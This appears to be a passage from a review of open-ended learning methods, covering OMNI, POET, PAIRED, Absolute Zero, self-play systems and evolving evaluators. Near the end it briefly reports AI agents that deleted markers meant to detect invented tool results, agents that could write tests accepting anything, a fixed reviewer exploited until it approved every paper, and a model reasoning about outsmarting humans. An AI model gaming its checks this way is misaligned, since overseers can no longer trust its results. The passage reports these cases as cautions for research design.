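OMNI trains an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). When choosing a task for each attempt, it favours those on which the agent's success rate is changing. For each task, it tracks a recent success rate and a second average that follows it more slowly. The gap between the two is the agent's learning progress. If the recent rate is 30% and the slower average is 10%, the gap is 20 points. Tasks that the agent always fails or always completes have a gap of zero, so it rarely practises them. A falling success rate also counts as learning progress, which brings the agent back to tasks it is forgetting. The full method gives extra weight to changes at low success rates and corrects for tasks that random actions would sometimes solve.

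The language model then receives a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well, a list of candidates, and a few examples of how to choose. It marks each candidate as interesting or boring, and the program multiplies the weight of the boring ones by 0.001. Suppose one interesting task and 90 boring ones have the same learning progress. Without the reduced weights, the agent would practise the interesting task about 1% of the time. With them, the share rises to 1 / (1 + 90 × 0.001), or about 92%.

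Zhang and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, in which they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 numerical repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. BabyAI is a grid of rooms with 1,364 tasks such as fetching a key and then opening a door. The third world, AI2-THOR, is a realistic kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks, where GPT-4 proposed new ones and also wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The table shows how many tasks the typical agent learned over ten runs:

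| World | Random choice of task | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks and repeats (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20% in the first two worlds and 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, the filter even helped the agent with the repetitive tasks it was steered away from, probably because an agent that can reliably find wood can also find seven pieces of it.

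The filter did almost as well as an oracle that used the researchers' own list of interesting tasks instead of the language model's choices. It also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", or combinations of two interesting tasks. But the researchers had decided in advance what counted as boring, and the prompt contained examples. The Crafter result therefore shows that GPT-3 could recognise a repeat, which is much easier than recognising a promising new direction.

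The kitchen result is harder to interpret because much of OMNI's lead may come from suggesting feasible tasks rather than interesting ones. The two baselines drew tasks at random, with up to ten steps each, and most were too hard to learn. OMNI told GPT-4 which tasks the agent could and could not do, and GPT-4 suggested next steps, such as picking up a knife that the agent could already recognise.

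### Environments written as code

In Crafter and BabyAI, people had supplied the full list of tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method by having a language model write each environment as a computer program. Earlier systems, such as POET with its obstacle courses, could only vary settings that people had defined. A program can in principle describe any task that a computer can simulate, but the experiments used a single physics simulator and mostly a single robot, which could roll, turn and jump.

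One bridge-crossing task shows how the system works. The archive started with three task descriptions in plain English, one of which was to cross a bridge with gaps. The robot learned this, and later also learned to cross a bridge with moving segments. Each new task then went through the following steps:

1. *Proposal.* The program picks a task from the archive at random, finds the tasks most similar to it, and asks a language model for something new, interesting and learnable. From the two bridges, the model proposed a rainbow-coloured bridge with both gaps and moving segments.
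2. *Code.* A language model turns the description into Python. For a moving bridge, the code has to place the robot at one end, move the segments, reward progress across, and end the attempt if the robot falls. It also includes a separate check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error messages and gets up to five chances to repair it.
3. *Interest filter.* A second prompt shows a language model the new task beside the most similar ones in the archive and asks whether it is interestingly different. A bridge that differed only in its colours ought to fail here. The combined bridge passed.
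4. *Training.* The robot practises, starting from the neural network that solved the most similar earlier task. For the combined bridge, this was the network trained on moving segments.
5. *Success check.* The robot learned to cross, so the task entered the archive as a success, and later proposals could build on it. After a failure, the model revises the environment and the robot tries again, and a task that stays unsolved enters the archive as a failure.

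The failures are useful too. After the robot failed to learn to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left the box out of later platform tasks. After the robot failed on terrain with many obstacles, the system produced a similar course with fewer.

In the run that included the bridges, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six. The interest filter rejected only one, so most of the judgement about interest happened in the first step, when the model chose what to propose. A longer run of 200 rounds skipped the training and assumed that the robot could solve every task. Starting from three task descriptions, it produced ball games, deliveries, and tasks with buttons and levers. Some clusters look less varied. Several tasks involved fetching an object and bringing it back, and differed in the rooms, the number of objects and whether the time limit was three or five minutes. Faldor and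 colleagues regard these as interesting variations, though a stricter judge might consider them trivial.

They also ran the system without its archive and, separately, without asking for interesting tasks or filtering for them. The full system covered a wider range of tasks than either version over three runs each, a difference they report as statistically significant at the 5% level. With so few runs, the exact form of their test cannot give a p-value below 5% even if every run of one version scores higher than every run of the other, so the finding is only suggestive. Over five runs each, the full system also produced more tasks that the robot solved and a language model rated as interesting. However, a system that filters its tasks with one language model has an advantage when another does the scoring.

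Only one part of the evaluation involves people. In a study with 50 participants, human judgements of whether the robot had completed a task matched the automatic success checks 72.7% of the time. This figure does not measure whether the tasks were worth setting.

Later systems use the two parts of this approach separately. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses environments written as code, but arranges them in sequences that close gaps in an agent's abilities, whereas OMNI-EPIC looks for individual interesting behaviours. In mathematics, several systems from 2026 use critic agents based on language models to decide which conjectures to pursue. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that nobody had checked such judges against the results that mathematicians single out.

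### Agreement with human judgement

The most direct comparison with human ratings is *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), which asked 63 people with college-level mathematics and 12 language models to rate how interesting competition-style problems were, from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, its average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from one half of the participants accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did. However, the study used only 18 problems, and one of them, the sum of 28 and 13, was easy to recognise as dull.

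The models matched individual people less well. Participants disagreed about most problems, while a typical model gave nearly the same rating each time. The researchers measured how far ratings would have to move, on average, to make one distribution match another. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the participants and about 20 between the participants and a typical model. Pooling the ratings of four models reduced the distance from the participants to 9.1, which suggests that a search could use several models as judges. Reasoning models also rated interest almost exactly in line with difficulty, whereas people's ratings of the two were only moderately related. A search that relied on such a model might favour tasks that are hard but not interesting.

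OMNI-EPIC's filter judges tasks written by a machine, and models agreed with people much less on machine-written problems. Mishra and colleagues had three of the models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones, and asked 30 people to rate some of the rest. The raters found many of them interesting, with average ratings of about 60. But even the model that agreed best with these ratings accounted for only about 11% of their variation, which could be chance. How well a model matched people's ratings of human-written problems did not predict how well it matched their ratings of these.

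Gangloff's study compares a language model's judgments with choices that mathematicians had already made, rather than with ratings. In Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, contributors mark the main results of each file, maintain lists of important theorems, and give some theorems names. Gangloff asked the model to rate theorems and measured how often it placed a singled-out theorem above an ordinary one from the same field. Chance would give 50%. From the statements alone, the model was right 76% of the time for main results and 81% for listed theorems. A simple formula based on features such as statement length and proof depth did slightly better, and the two together reached 81% and 87%. When the model could also see the proofs, it matched the formula on main results and beat it on listed theorems, which Gangloff attributes to its knowledge of the results that people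 teach and survey.

Two further tests are closer to what an open-ended search needs. The first tested the exact problem OMNI set out to solve. A language model wrote duller variants of 1,467 singled-out results, for example by weakening a theorem or restricting it to a special case. With trivial variants left out, the judge ranked the real result first in 45% of cases, compared with 26% for random choice. The second test concerned definitions, which resemble stepping stones because their value lies in what they make possible. The judge picked out the main definitions only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while counting how often later work used each definition picked them out 68% of the time.

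Outside mathematics, the results are less encouraging. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model scored the same human-written stories. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, their agreement was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The model could recognise detailed stories to some extent, but its surprise scores did not predict what surprised readers.

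These findings fit the worry that a judge trained on existing text rewards whatever resembles that text, but they don't prove it. People may also share some of the preference for the familiar. Gangloff found that mathematicians were less likely to single out a theorem if a general language model assigned low probability to the text of its statement.

### Whether models keep having the same ideas

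Using several judges helps only if they differ, and the same is true of the models that propose the tasks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

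Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar. Jiang and colleagues compared such pairs with answers to unrelated requests, which typically have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, and they now describe this comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs in the Hivemind data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains only part of their similarity.

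They also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but others compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Of the 12 topics, time had some of the least varied answers. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety, which suggests that the models can produce unusual ideas but seldom do by default. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the Hivemind is real, partly because nobody had collected human answers to the same requests.

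Studies of other tasks do include a human baseline. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of ideas, such as new businesses or unusual uses for objects. In all five, the ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 were more alike than those from people. These models are several years old, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports something similar for science. Given the earlier literature behind real papers, models often proposed combining a prominent technique with something close to it. Human researchers more often made a narrower change, such as replacing one fragile component of a method. Each of the models' ideas could seem reasonable, but together they covered a much smaller range. Better prompts may not be enough to change this, because *IDEAFix* (2026) found that they made individual ideas more novel but the ideas of different models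 stayed alike.

A filter for interesting ideas can't fully compensate for a generator that produces a narrow range of ideas, because it only chooses among those it receives. OMNI-EPIC's archive may help more, since the model is given some of its earlier proposals. Runs without an archive produced less variety, which is consistent with this.

### A judge trained on text up to 1900

A language model that had read everything published up to 1900 and nothing later might have recognised quantum theory as interesting, because it would have known the puzzles that led there. Physicists had measured the light that hot objects give off, and no accepted theory explained the measurements. At the end of 1900, Max Planck derived a formula that fit them by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts. A model that had read about the puzzle would probably have rated a solution highly.

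Quantum theory's later claims are a harder test. By the late 1920s, physicists were saying that a particle has no definite position until someone measures it, which a judge with the taste of 1900 might have dismissed as a mistake or mysticism. Gangloff's result on definitions suggests that such a judge might also have had difficulty with Planck's original step. The smallest amount of energy was a new concept whose value became clear only through use, and Planck himself at first treated it as little more than a mathematical device.

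The physicists who developed quantum theory had learned from the same old texts, so training that ends in 1900 doesn't rule out recognising the theory. But experiments kept changing the physicists' beliefs, while a frozen model's weights don't change. A judge that measured interest by compression, one of the formulas from earlier research, might also have done better than one that imitates people. Such a judge adds the bits needed to state a theory to the bits needed to record all observations given that theory, and rates a discovery by how much it shortens the total. If the old theory takes 100 bits and the observations another 1,000, a stranger theory that takes 150 bits but cuts the observations to 700 saves 250 bits. The judge would give it the same rating even if it sounded absurd.

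Researchers have trained models on old text, though not to test this question. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a model with a cutoff of 1900 needed 40% more bits to encode text from after its cutoff than text from before it. A modern model with a cutoff of 2023 needed 42% more, so the gap is not specific to that period. These figures measure how predictable the later text is, not whether the model would find the ideas in it worth pursuing.

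There is some evidence that a judge's assessments of what is interesting stay reliable over shorter periods. Gangloff tested the judge on 1,418 mathematics papers posted after its release, asking it to pick the results that authors had stated in their introductions. It did slightly better on these than on papers from 2010 to 2018, so its performance was not simply due to memorizing which results became well known. However, new papers in an established field depart much less from earlier work than quantum theory did.

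OMNI's judge need not stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues expected a search to exploit any fixed judge eventually, and suggested retraining it on human ratings of its choices as often as necessary. They did not test this, and it would again rely on people to judge what is interesting. Faldor and colleagues hypothesise that a model could generalise well beyond human data if it sees a growing archive of discoveries. If so, the judge might need less retraining, but they leave the hypothesis to future research.

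Retraining the judge only on what the search discovers would also fail to correct its wrong rejections. The search pursues the ideas that the judge approved, so an idea the judge wrongly rejected would never appear in the new training data. If the judge of 1900 had dismissed energy packets, more text about the ideas it preferred would not have corrected it. To correct such errors, the search would have to pursue some ideas that the judge rates poorly and check the results. Gangloff similarly suggests that an exploring system could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by how much later work uses them.

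## Tasks that the system sets for itself

Other systems rely less on judging which tasks are interesting and generate tasks that suit the agent's current level. Agents can run out of tasks on a fixed benchmark, but they never would if a system could do this indefinitely.

### Obstacle courses that grow with the robots

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot while training agents to cross them. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the robot. The program starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three steps.

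First, it makes new courses by randomly changing the settings of existing ones, such as the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps and the roughness of the ground. It does this only with courses whose agents score at least 200 points. A new course joins the collection only if the agent that starts on it scores between 50 and 300. The robot loses 100 points if it falls, and it solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230. The 50-to-300 range therefore excludes courses on which the robot fails almost at once and courses it has nearly mastered.

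Second, every agent trains for a while on its own course. Third, the program tries agents on one another's courses, and if one does better than the course's own agent, a copy of it replaces that agent. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to move without fully standing up. A copy of it then trained on a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. When the program moved that agent back to flat ground, it went on to score 349, while the agent with the old crouching gait reached 309 with the same amount of training.

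POET created and solved courses that agents could not learn directly. Wang and colleagues took five of these courses and trained new agents from scratch on each, five times per course, with the same learning method. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, because the agents had learned to stop in front of a difficult obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. The researchers also tried raising the difficulty step by step from flat ground to the target course, with as much computation as POET had spent on it. This often worked for the easiest of three levels of difficulty but not for the other two. Without the transfer of agents between courses, POET solved none of the hardest courses.

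These comparisons favour POET because it had already solved all the target courses. The experiments show that a branching search can reach skills that a direct search misses, which is the argument for stepping stones. They don't show that it would reach a particular skill chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee this.

POET also ran out of new courses. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), counted the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent so far and that the system later solved. In the original version, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds because a handful of settings can produce only a limited range of obstacles. The improved version generates terrain with a growing neural network, so the shapes can become arbitrarily detailed. Its count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after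 30,000.

Detailed terrain no longer has settings to compare, so the improved version measures a course's novelty by how differently it ranks the agents from other courses. A robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first on a course with high stumps. A course that changes the ranking probably poses a new kind of challenge. Unlike the behaviour descriptions in novelty search, this measure doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which features of a course matter. But *Enhanced POET* predicts that the supply of new challenges will eventually run out, because a walking robot can physically cross only so many things.

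### Choosing tasks by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points are hand-picked. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) replaces them with regret, the difference between the best possible score on a task and the agent's own score. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the paper's method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. PAIRED trains three neural networks together. One designs mazes, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to reach the goal in each maze. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.

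Suppose that reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, less for a longer route, and that the designer considers four mazes. The scores are invented:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall to walk around | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second maze gives the designer the highest reward. It is the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, and the antagonist's success proves that a solution exists. Once the protagonist also scores 0.8 there, the reward drops to zero and the winding corridor becomes the best choice, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves. A designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would gain as much from the walled-off goal as from the corridor. Placing blocks at random rarely produces walls.

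Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. In a labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents whose designer only tried to make them fail and none for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. But PAIRED can't distinguish an impossible maze from one that is too hard for both agents, since the designer's reward is zero in both cases. The method therefore needs the antagonist to stay somewhat ahead of the protagonist.

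Many later methods drop the second agent and estimate regret from the learner's own records. One estimate measures how far the agent's results exceed its predictions, and another compares its predictions with its best result so far on the same task. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether these estimates pick out layouts that the agent can solve sometimes but not always. They used 2,500 layouts in which a simulated robot has to find its way around obstacles, with equal numbers at every level of success. They measured how well a layout fits this description as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

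The second estimate was unrelated to this measure and rose slightly with the success rate. The first was only weakly related to it and was often high for layouts that the agent had already mastered. An agent that trains on layouts chosen this way wastes much of its time. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts its own results badly because it sees only part of its surroundings. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it exactly, so these results do not refute the theory behind PAIRED. Choosing layouts by p(1 − p) beat the existing methods in all four of the study's test domains. Researchers still use the older estimates, though. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the first one to decide which tasks to repeat.

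### Absolute Zero: programs as tasks

A maze designer can only produce mazes, but a language model can produce tasks that are computer programs, a much wider class. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to propose and solve programming puzzles. This method changes the model's weights, whereas self-rewriting agents keep the model frozen and change the scaffold.

In each round, the model first acts as proposer. Given some of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different, it writes a short program and an input for that program. A Python interpreter runs the program to find the output and also serves as the verifier, which decides whether an answer is correct. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs on two runs.

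Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, and the input is [1, 2, 4], so the output is 20. The same model now acts as solver, and the system can turn the program into three types of task:

- *Deduction.* The solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 20.
- *Abduction.* The solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. The answer [2, 4, 7] would also count, because the interpreter only checks that the result is 20.
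- *Induction.* The proposer writes several more inputs and a short description of the program. The solver sees the description and half of the input–output pairs, and has to write a program that also works for the other half.

The solver earns a point for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate over several attempts at a task, but gets nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds.

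Zhao and colleagues describe this as a preference for moderate difficulty, but the formula favours hard tasks. If the solver makes eight attempts, a task it solves four times earns the proposer 0.5, and a task it solves only once earns 0.875. The only deterrent to harder tasks is the chance that all eight attempts fail, which earns the proposer nothing. For a task with a true success rate of p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%. With 64 attempts, it would be highest when p is about 6%. Rutherford and colleagues' measure would be highest at 50% in either case.

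The first round starts from a single program, which returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. They measured progress on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which played a part in the training. The table shows average scores for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, before and after training on different sources of tasks:

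| Starting model | Training tasks | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding version | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding version | 22,000 coding tasks chosen by people | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Coding version | Self-generated | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| General version | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General version | 57,000 maths tasks chosen by people | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| General version | Self-generated | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

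The gain in mathematics is remarkable because the model practised only on small programs. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the best rival of the same size by 1.8 points, but that rival started from the general version of the model. From the same starting point, training on self-generated tasks did slightly worse than training on human ones. This suggests that the tasks the model invented improved it about as much as tens of thousands of tasks that people had collected.

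Larger models improved more. The overall gain was 5.7 points for a model with three billion weights, 10.2 for seven billion and 13.2 for fourteen billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the general version of the model with parts of the system removed. With deduction tasks only, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.3. Without earlier puzzles in the proposer's instructions, it fell to 43.8, perhaps because the new puzzles were less varied. When the researchers trained the model only to solve tasks and prompted it to propose them, it still scored 45.4, so four-fifths of the gain over the starting model came without training it to set good tasks. Each version has only one score, so small differences may be noise.

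### Other verifiers, or none

An interpreter can check only what a program computes. *SPICE* (2025), from Meta, instead takes its tasks from a large collection of documents. One model alternates between writing questions based on the documents and answering those questions, and the documents determine the correct answers. The reported gains are 8.9% on mathematics and 9.8% on general reasoning benchmarks.

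R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no external check. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes it as the first method of this kind in which the model supplies both the questions and the answers. The proposer's reward depends on how much the solver's repeated answers to a question agree.

Agreement among a solver's answers is a poor substitute for correctness on hard questions. Suppose the system samples eleven answers to each question and treats the most frequent one as correct, and each question has one tempting wrong answer. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the most frequent answer is almost always correct. At 60% it is correct for about three questions in four, and at 40% for only one in four. A proposer rewarded more for harder questions would therefore steadily make the answers the solver trains on less accurate, and training would make the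 solver repeat its own mistakes more consistently.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies self-play to software repair, the usual task of self-rewriting agents. One model again has two roles, both with access to a terminal and an editor inside a sealed copy of a codebase. In the first role, it plants a bug, for example by making a date function skip the last day of each month. The system runs the code to confirm that the bug causes a reproducible failure. In the second role, the model tries to repair the bug, and tests decide whether it succeeded. A failed repair can become a new, more complicated bug for another attempt. The system trains the model on both roles, and the reward for planting bugs depends partly on how the repairs turn out. This training doesn't need human-written bug reports, which are scarce and which benchmarks such as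 SWE-bench rely on.

### Does the supply of tasks run out?

A language model can write any number of programs, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a programming language can express any computation. But a system may not propose everything it could. The farming game with ever larger farms also has an unlimited supply of tasks.

The clearest evidence of stalling comes from R-Zero. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early in training, around when the solver also stops improving, and that the usual measures of diversity don't detect this. It argues that the proposer stagnates because, unlike in a game such as Go, nothing outside the model confirms that a question in ordinary language is difficult. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a similar failure, the "Diversity Illusion", in which the questions only appear varied.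 Its remedies include a memory-based penalty and a measure of variety by skill, which suggest that questions can look new while returning to old material or exercising the same ability.

A verifier helps a great deal when a system sets its own tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested this with a proposer that writes Python functions and a solver that predicts their output, and again with a small invented language that has 15 operators and only integer results. Each task was run with seven versions of the training, varying how the two roles earned reward and whether an interpreter screened the proposals. Without the screening, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward. It even collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used correct answers from the interpreter while the solver's reward came only from the model itself. One plausible reason is that such a proposer gets better at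 finding questions the solver answers wrongly, while the solver cannot learn that it was wrong.

Even with a verifier, variety tends to shrink. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied Absolute Zero during training and found that the proposer's questions became harder, as the reward formula would predict. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, fell throughout. It also falls in ordinary reinforcement learning on human tasks, so self-play isn't the only cause. The decline was slower when the researchers did not train the proposer, and Zhao and colleagues found that training it adds only about 1.4 points, so it is unclear whether doing so is worthwhile in a long run.

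*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) predicts worse problems when no verifier exists. A proposer following its own tendencies will favour clean, familiar tasks over rare ones such as subtle metaphors or logical paradoxes. Difficulty also becomes hard to define without a reliable success rate, and the tasks may swing between trivial and impossible.

Some systems keep improving for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026) uses no external data to train models that handle both images and text. In one case the score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% over three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising at the fifth, when it reached 56.6%. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later plateau, since POET's plateau did not become visible until round 20,000.

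Some researchers have responded by reintroducing human material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* introduces R-Few, which shows the proposer a few human-written examples, filters tasks by difficulty, and trains on both human and generated tasks. SPICE uses documents for a similar purpose on a larger scale. The supply of tasks lasts longer as a result, but its variety comes from the human material.

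### What people still supply

Absolute Zero comes closer than most systems to working without a human target. No one chose its individual tasks, and its benchmarks only measured its performance, with no influence on which tasks it kept. Zhao and colleagues write that the learner generates its own tasks and goals without an external supervisor defining them.

People still decided what form those tasks could take. The system accepts only deterministic programs in one programming language and turns them into three types of question, so it can't produce a puzzle about persuading a customer, for example. People also wrote the reward formula, which favors hard tasks, and chose a verifier that relies only on the interpreter's output. Zhao and colleagues propose the web, simulated worlds or the real world as alternative sources of feedback. They also suggest that the model might learn how to turn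 a proposal into a valid task, which would leave one more of these choices to the model.

The starting model may be the largest human contribution to Absolute Zero. "Zero data" means no additional data, since Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a vast amount of human code and mathematics before it proposed its first puzzle. The coding version started out worse at mathematics than the general version but ended up better, which suggests that self-play builds on what is already in the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, Absolute Zero raised the average only from 16.0 to 19.2.

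POET changes the course its robot must cross but not what counts as success on it. People supplied the robot's body, the physics and the rule that moving forward earns points, and Wang and colleagues leave the invention of new rewards to later work. PAIRED's designer places the walls, the goal and the starting point, but the task is always to reach the goal. OMNI-EPIC goes further by having a language model write both the environment and its success check, though it chooses what to attempt using a model of human taste.

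Systems that depend on fewer human choices still need supervision. When Zhao and colleagues trained the Llama model, one of its chains of reasoning included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They cite several such cases as a reason for continued oversight, though a stray sentence from a small model proves little about its behaviour.

### Inside a self-rewriting agent

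The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests letting a coding agent's tasks change along with the agent, and most of the parts needed for this already exist. An agent with a frozen model could be prompted to plant bugs in existing software, and running the tests would confirm them, as in Self-play SWE-RL. Zhao and colleagues' solver-only experiment is a hint that a prompted proposer may be good enough, although the proposer's weights were still changing as the solver learned.

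The archive could help choose among the tasks. If one archived agent repairs a planted bug and the intended parent does not, the bug is fixable but beyond the parent's current ability. This is PAIRED's test with the other archived agents as antagonists, and it doesn't require estimating regret from the agent's own predictions. Enhanced POET's novelty measure would also apply, since a planted bug on which the archived agents rank in an unusual order probably requires something new. Neither method could identify a valuable task that every archived agent fails.

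Comparing agents would become harder if each new agent faced new tasks, because one that solves 50% may have had easier tasks than one that solves 40%. Testing all earlier agents on all new tasks would fix this, but it would be expensive. Suppose a run of 80 rounds builds up an archive of about 40 agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate of working agents implies, and every agent in the archive attempts ten new tasks per round. That adds about 16,000 attempts. At the original system's cost of roughly $350 for 60 attempts, they would cost more than $90,000, over four times as much as the whole original run. Using cheaper models and retesting only a few leading agents would reduce the cost.

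The agents must also be unable to exploit tasks they help to write. An agent could plant bugs that it already knows how to fix, or write tests that accept anything. One line of agents did something similar when it deleted the markers meant to detect invented tool results. The verifier and the rule that rewards tasks would have to stay outside the code that the agents can edit. Researchers would also need a fixed benchmark that never influences the search, because a rising score on self-made tasks could mean only that the tasks had become easier.

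By late 2026, the two lines of work still seem largely separate. The Darwin Gödel Machine, its successors and AIDE² all rewrite the scaffold while people supply the tasks. In their August 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues group self-play between proposers and solvers with methods that change a model's weights, separately from those that rewrite the scaffold. One of their examples, Tool-R0, trains a task generator together with a solver that uses tools. Xu and colleagues' card-game experiment comes closest to combining the two approaches. Its hyperagents rewrote their own scaffolds while practising on fresh deals, but people had written the program that dealt the cards.

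## Evaluators and opponents that change with the agent

No interpreter or test suite can check whether a scientific paper is good. A search for agents that write better papers therefore needs an evaluator, a model or agent that grades other agents' work. If the evaluator never changes, the agents may learn to satisfy it completely. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports such a search with a fixed AI reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's papers, so its verdicts could no longer distinguish a good writer from a better one.

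Their own system improves the evaluators together with the agents. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their competitors. Van Valen took the name from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen has to run to stay in the same place.

### How the evaluator gets replaced

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a modified version of hyperagents that picks parents by the success of their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. Each entry in its archive holds several agents that share code, such as a paper writer, a paper reviewer and a meta-agent that can edit all three, so the search evolves reviewers as well as writers.

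The program divides the search into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen reviewer grades every writer. Meanwhile, the program tests newly evolved reviewers, called challengers, on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. The anchor for paper reviewers is a set of 100 papers. People had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. The meta-agent never sees the anchor results.

At the end of the epoch, the challenger with the best anchor score replaces the frozen reviewer, but only if it beats the reviewer's score. The score is deliberately cautious. For a reviewer with S right and F wrong answers, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, an accuracy the reviewer has about a 95% chance of exceeding. A challenger with 9 of 10 answers right scores about 0.64, while a reviewer with 80 of 100 right scores about 0.73 and keeps its place.

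After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps scores from other sources, such as the results of running code. The following invented archive shows why this matters. Three coding agents have each attempted 20 tasks with automatic tests, and a code reviewer has judged 20 of each agent's patches. A stricter reviewer then takes over and judges the same 20 patches. The last three columns show the share of successes among all the results that count:

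| Agent | Tests passed | Old reviewer approved | New reviewer approved | Before replacement | After, old verdicts erased | After, old verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 8 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| B | 13 | 14 | 12 | 67.5% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| C | 10 | 15 | 11 | 62.5% | 52.5% | 60.0% |

Agent A leads at first because the old reviewer approved everything it wrote. When the program erases the old verdicts, A falls to last place and B becomes the favourite. If the program kept them, A would stay in front. Iacob and colleagues found that a new evaluator barely changed the ranking in a control run that kept the old verdicts. With erasure, replacing the evaluator changed the ranking permanently, although the best line of agents usually survived.

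Regrading old work costs money, so the program considers replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, this limits the regrading for one evaluator to about 25,000 verdicts. Regrading everything after each evaluation could take about 75 million.

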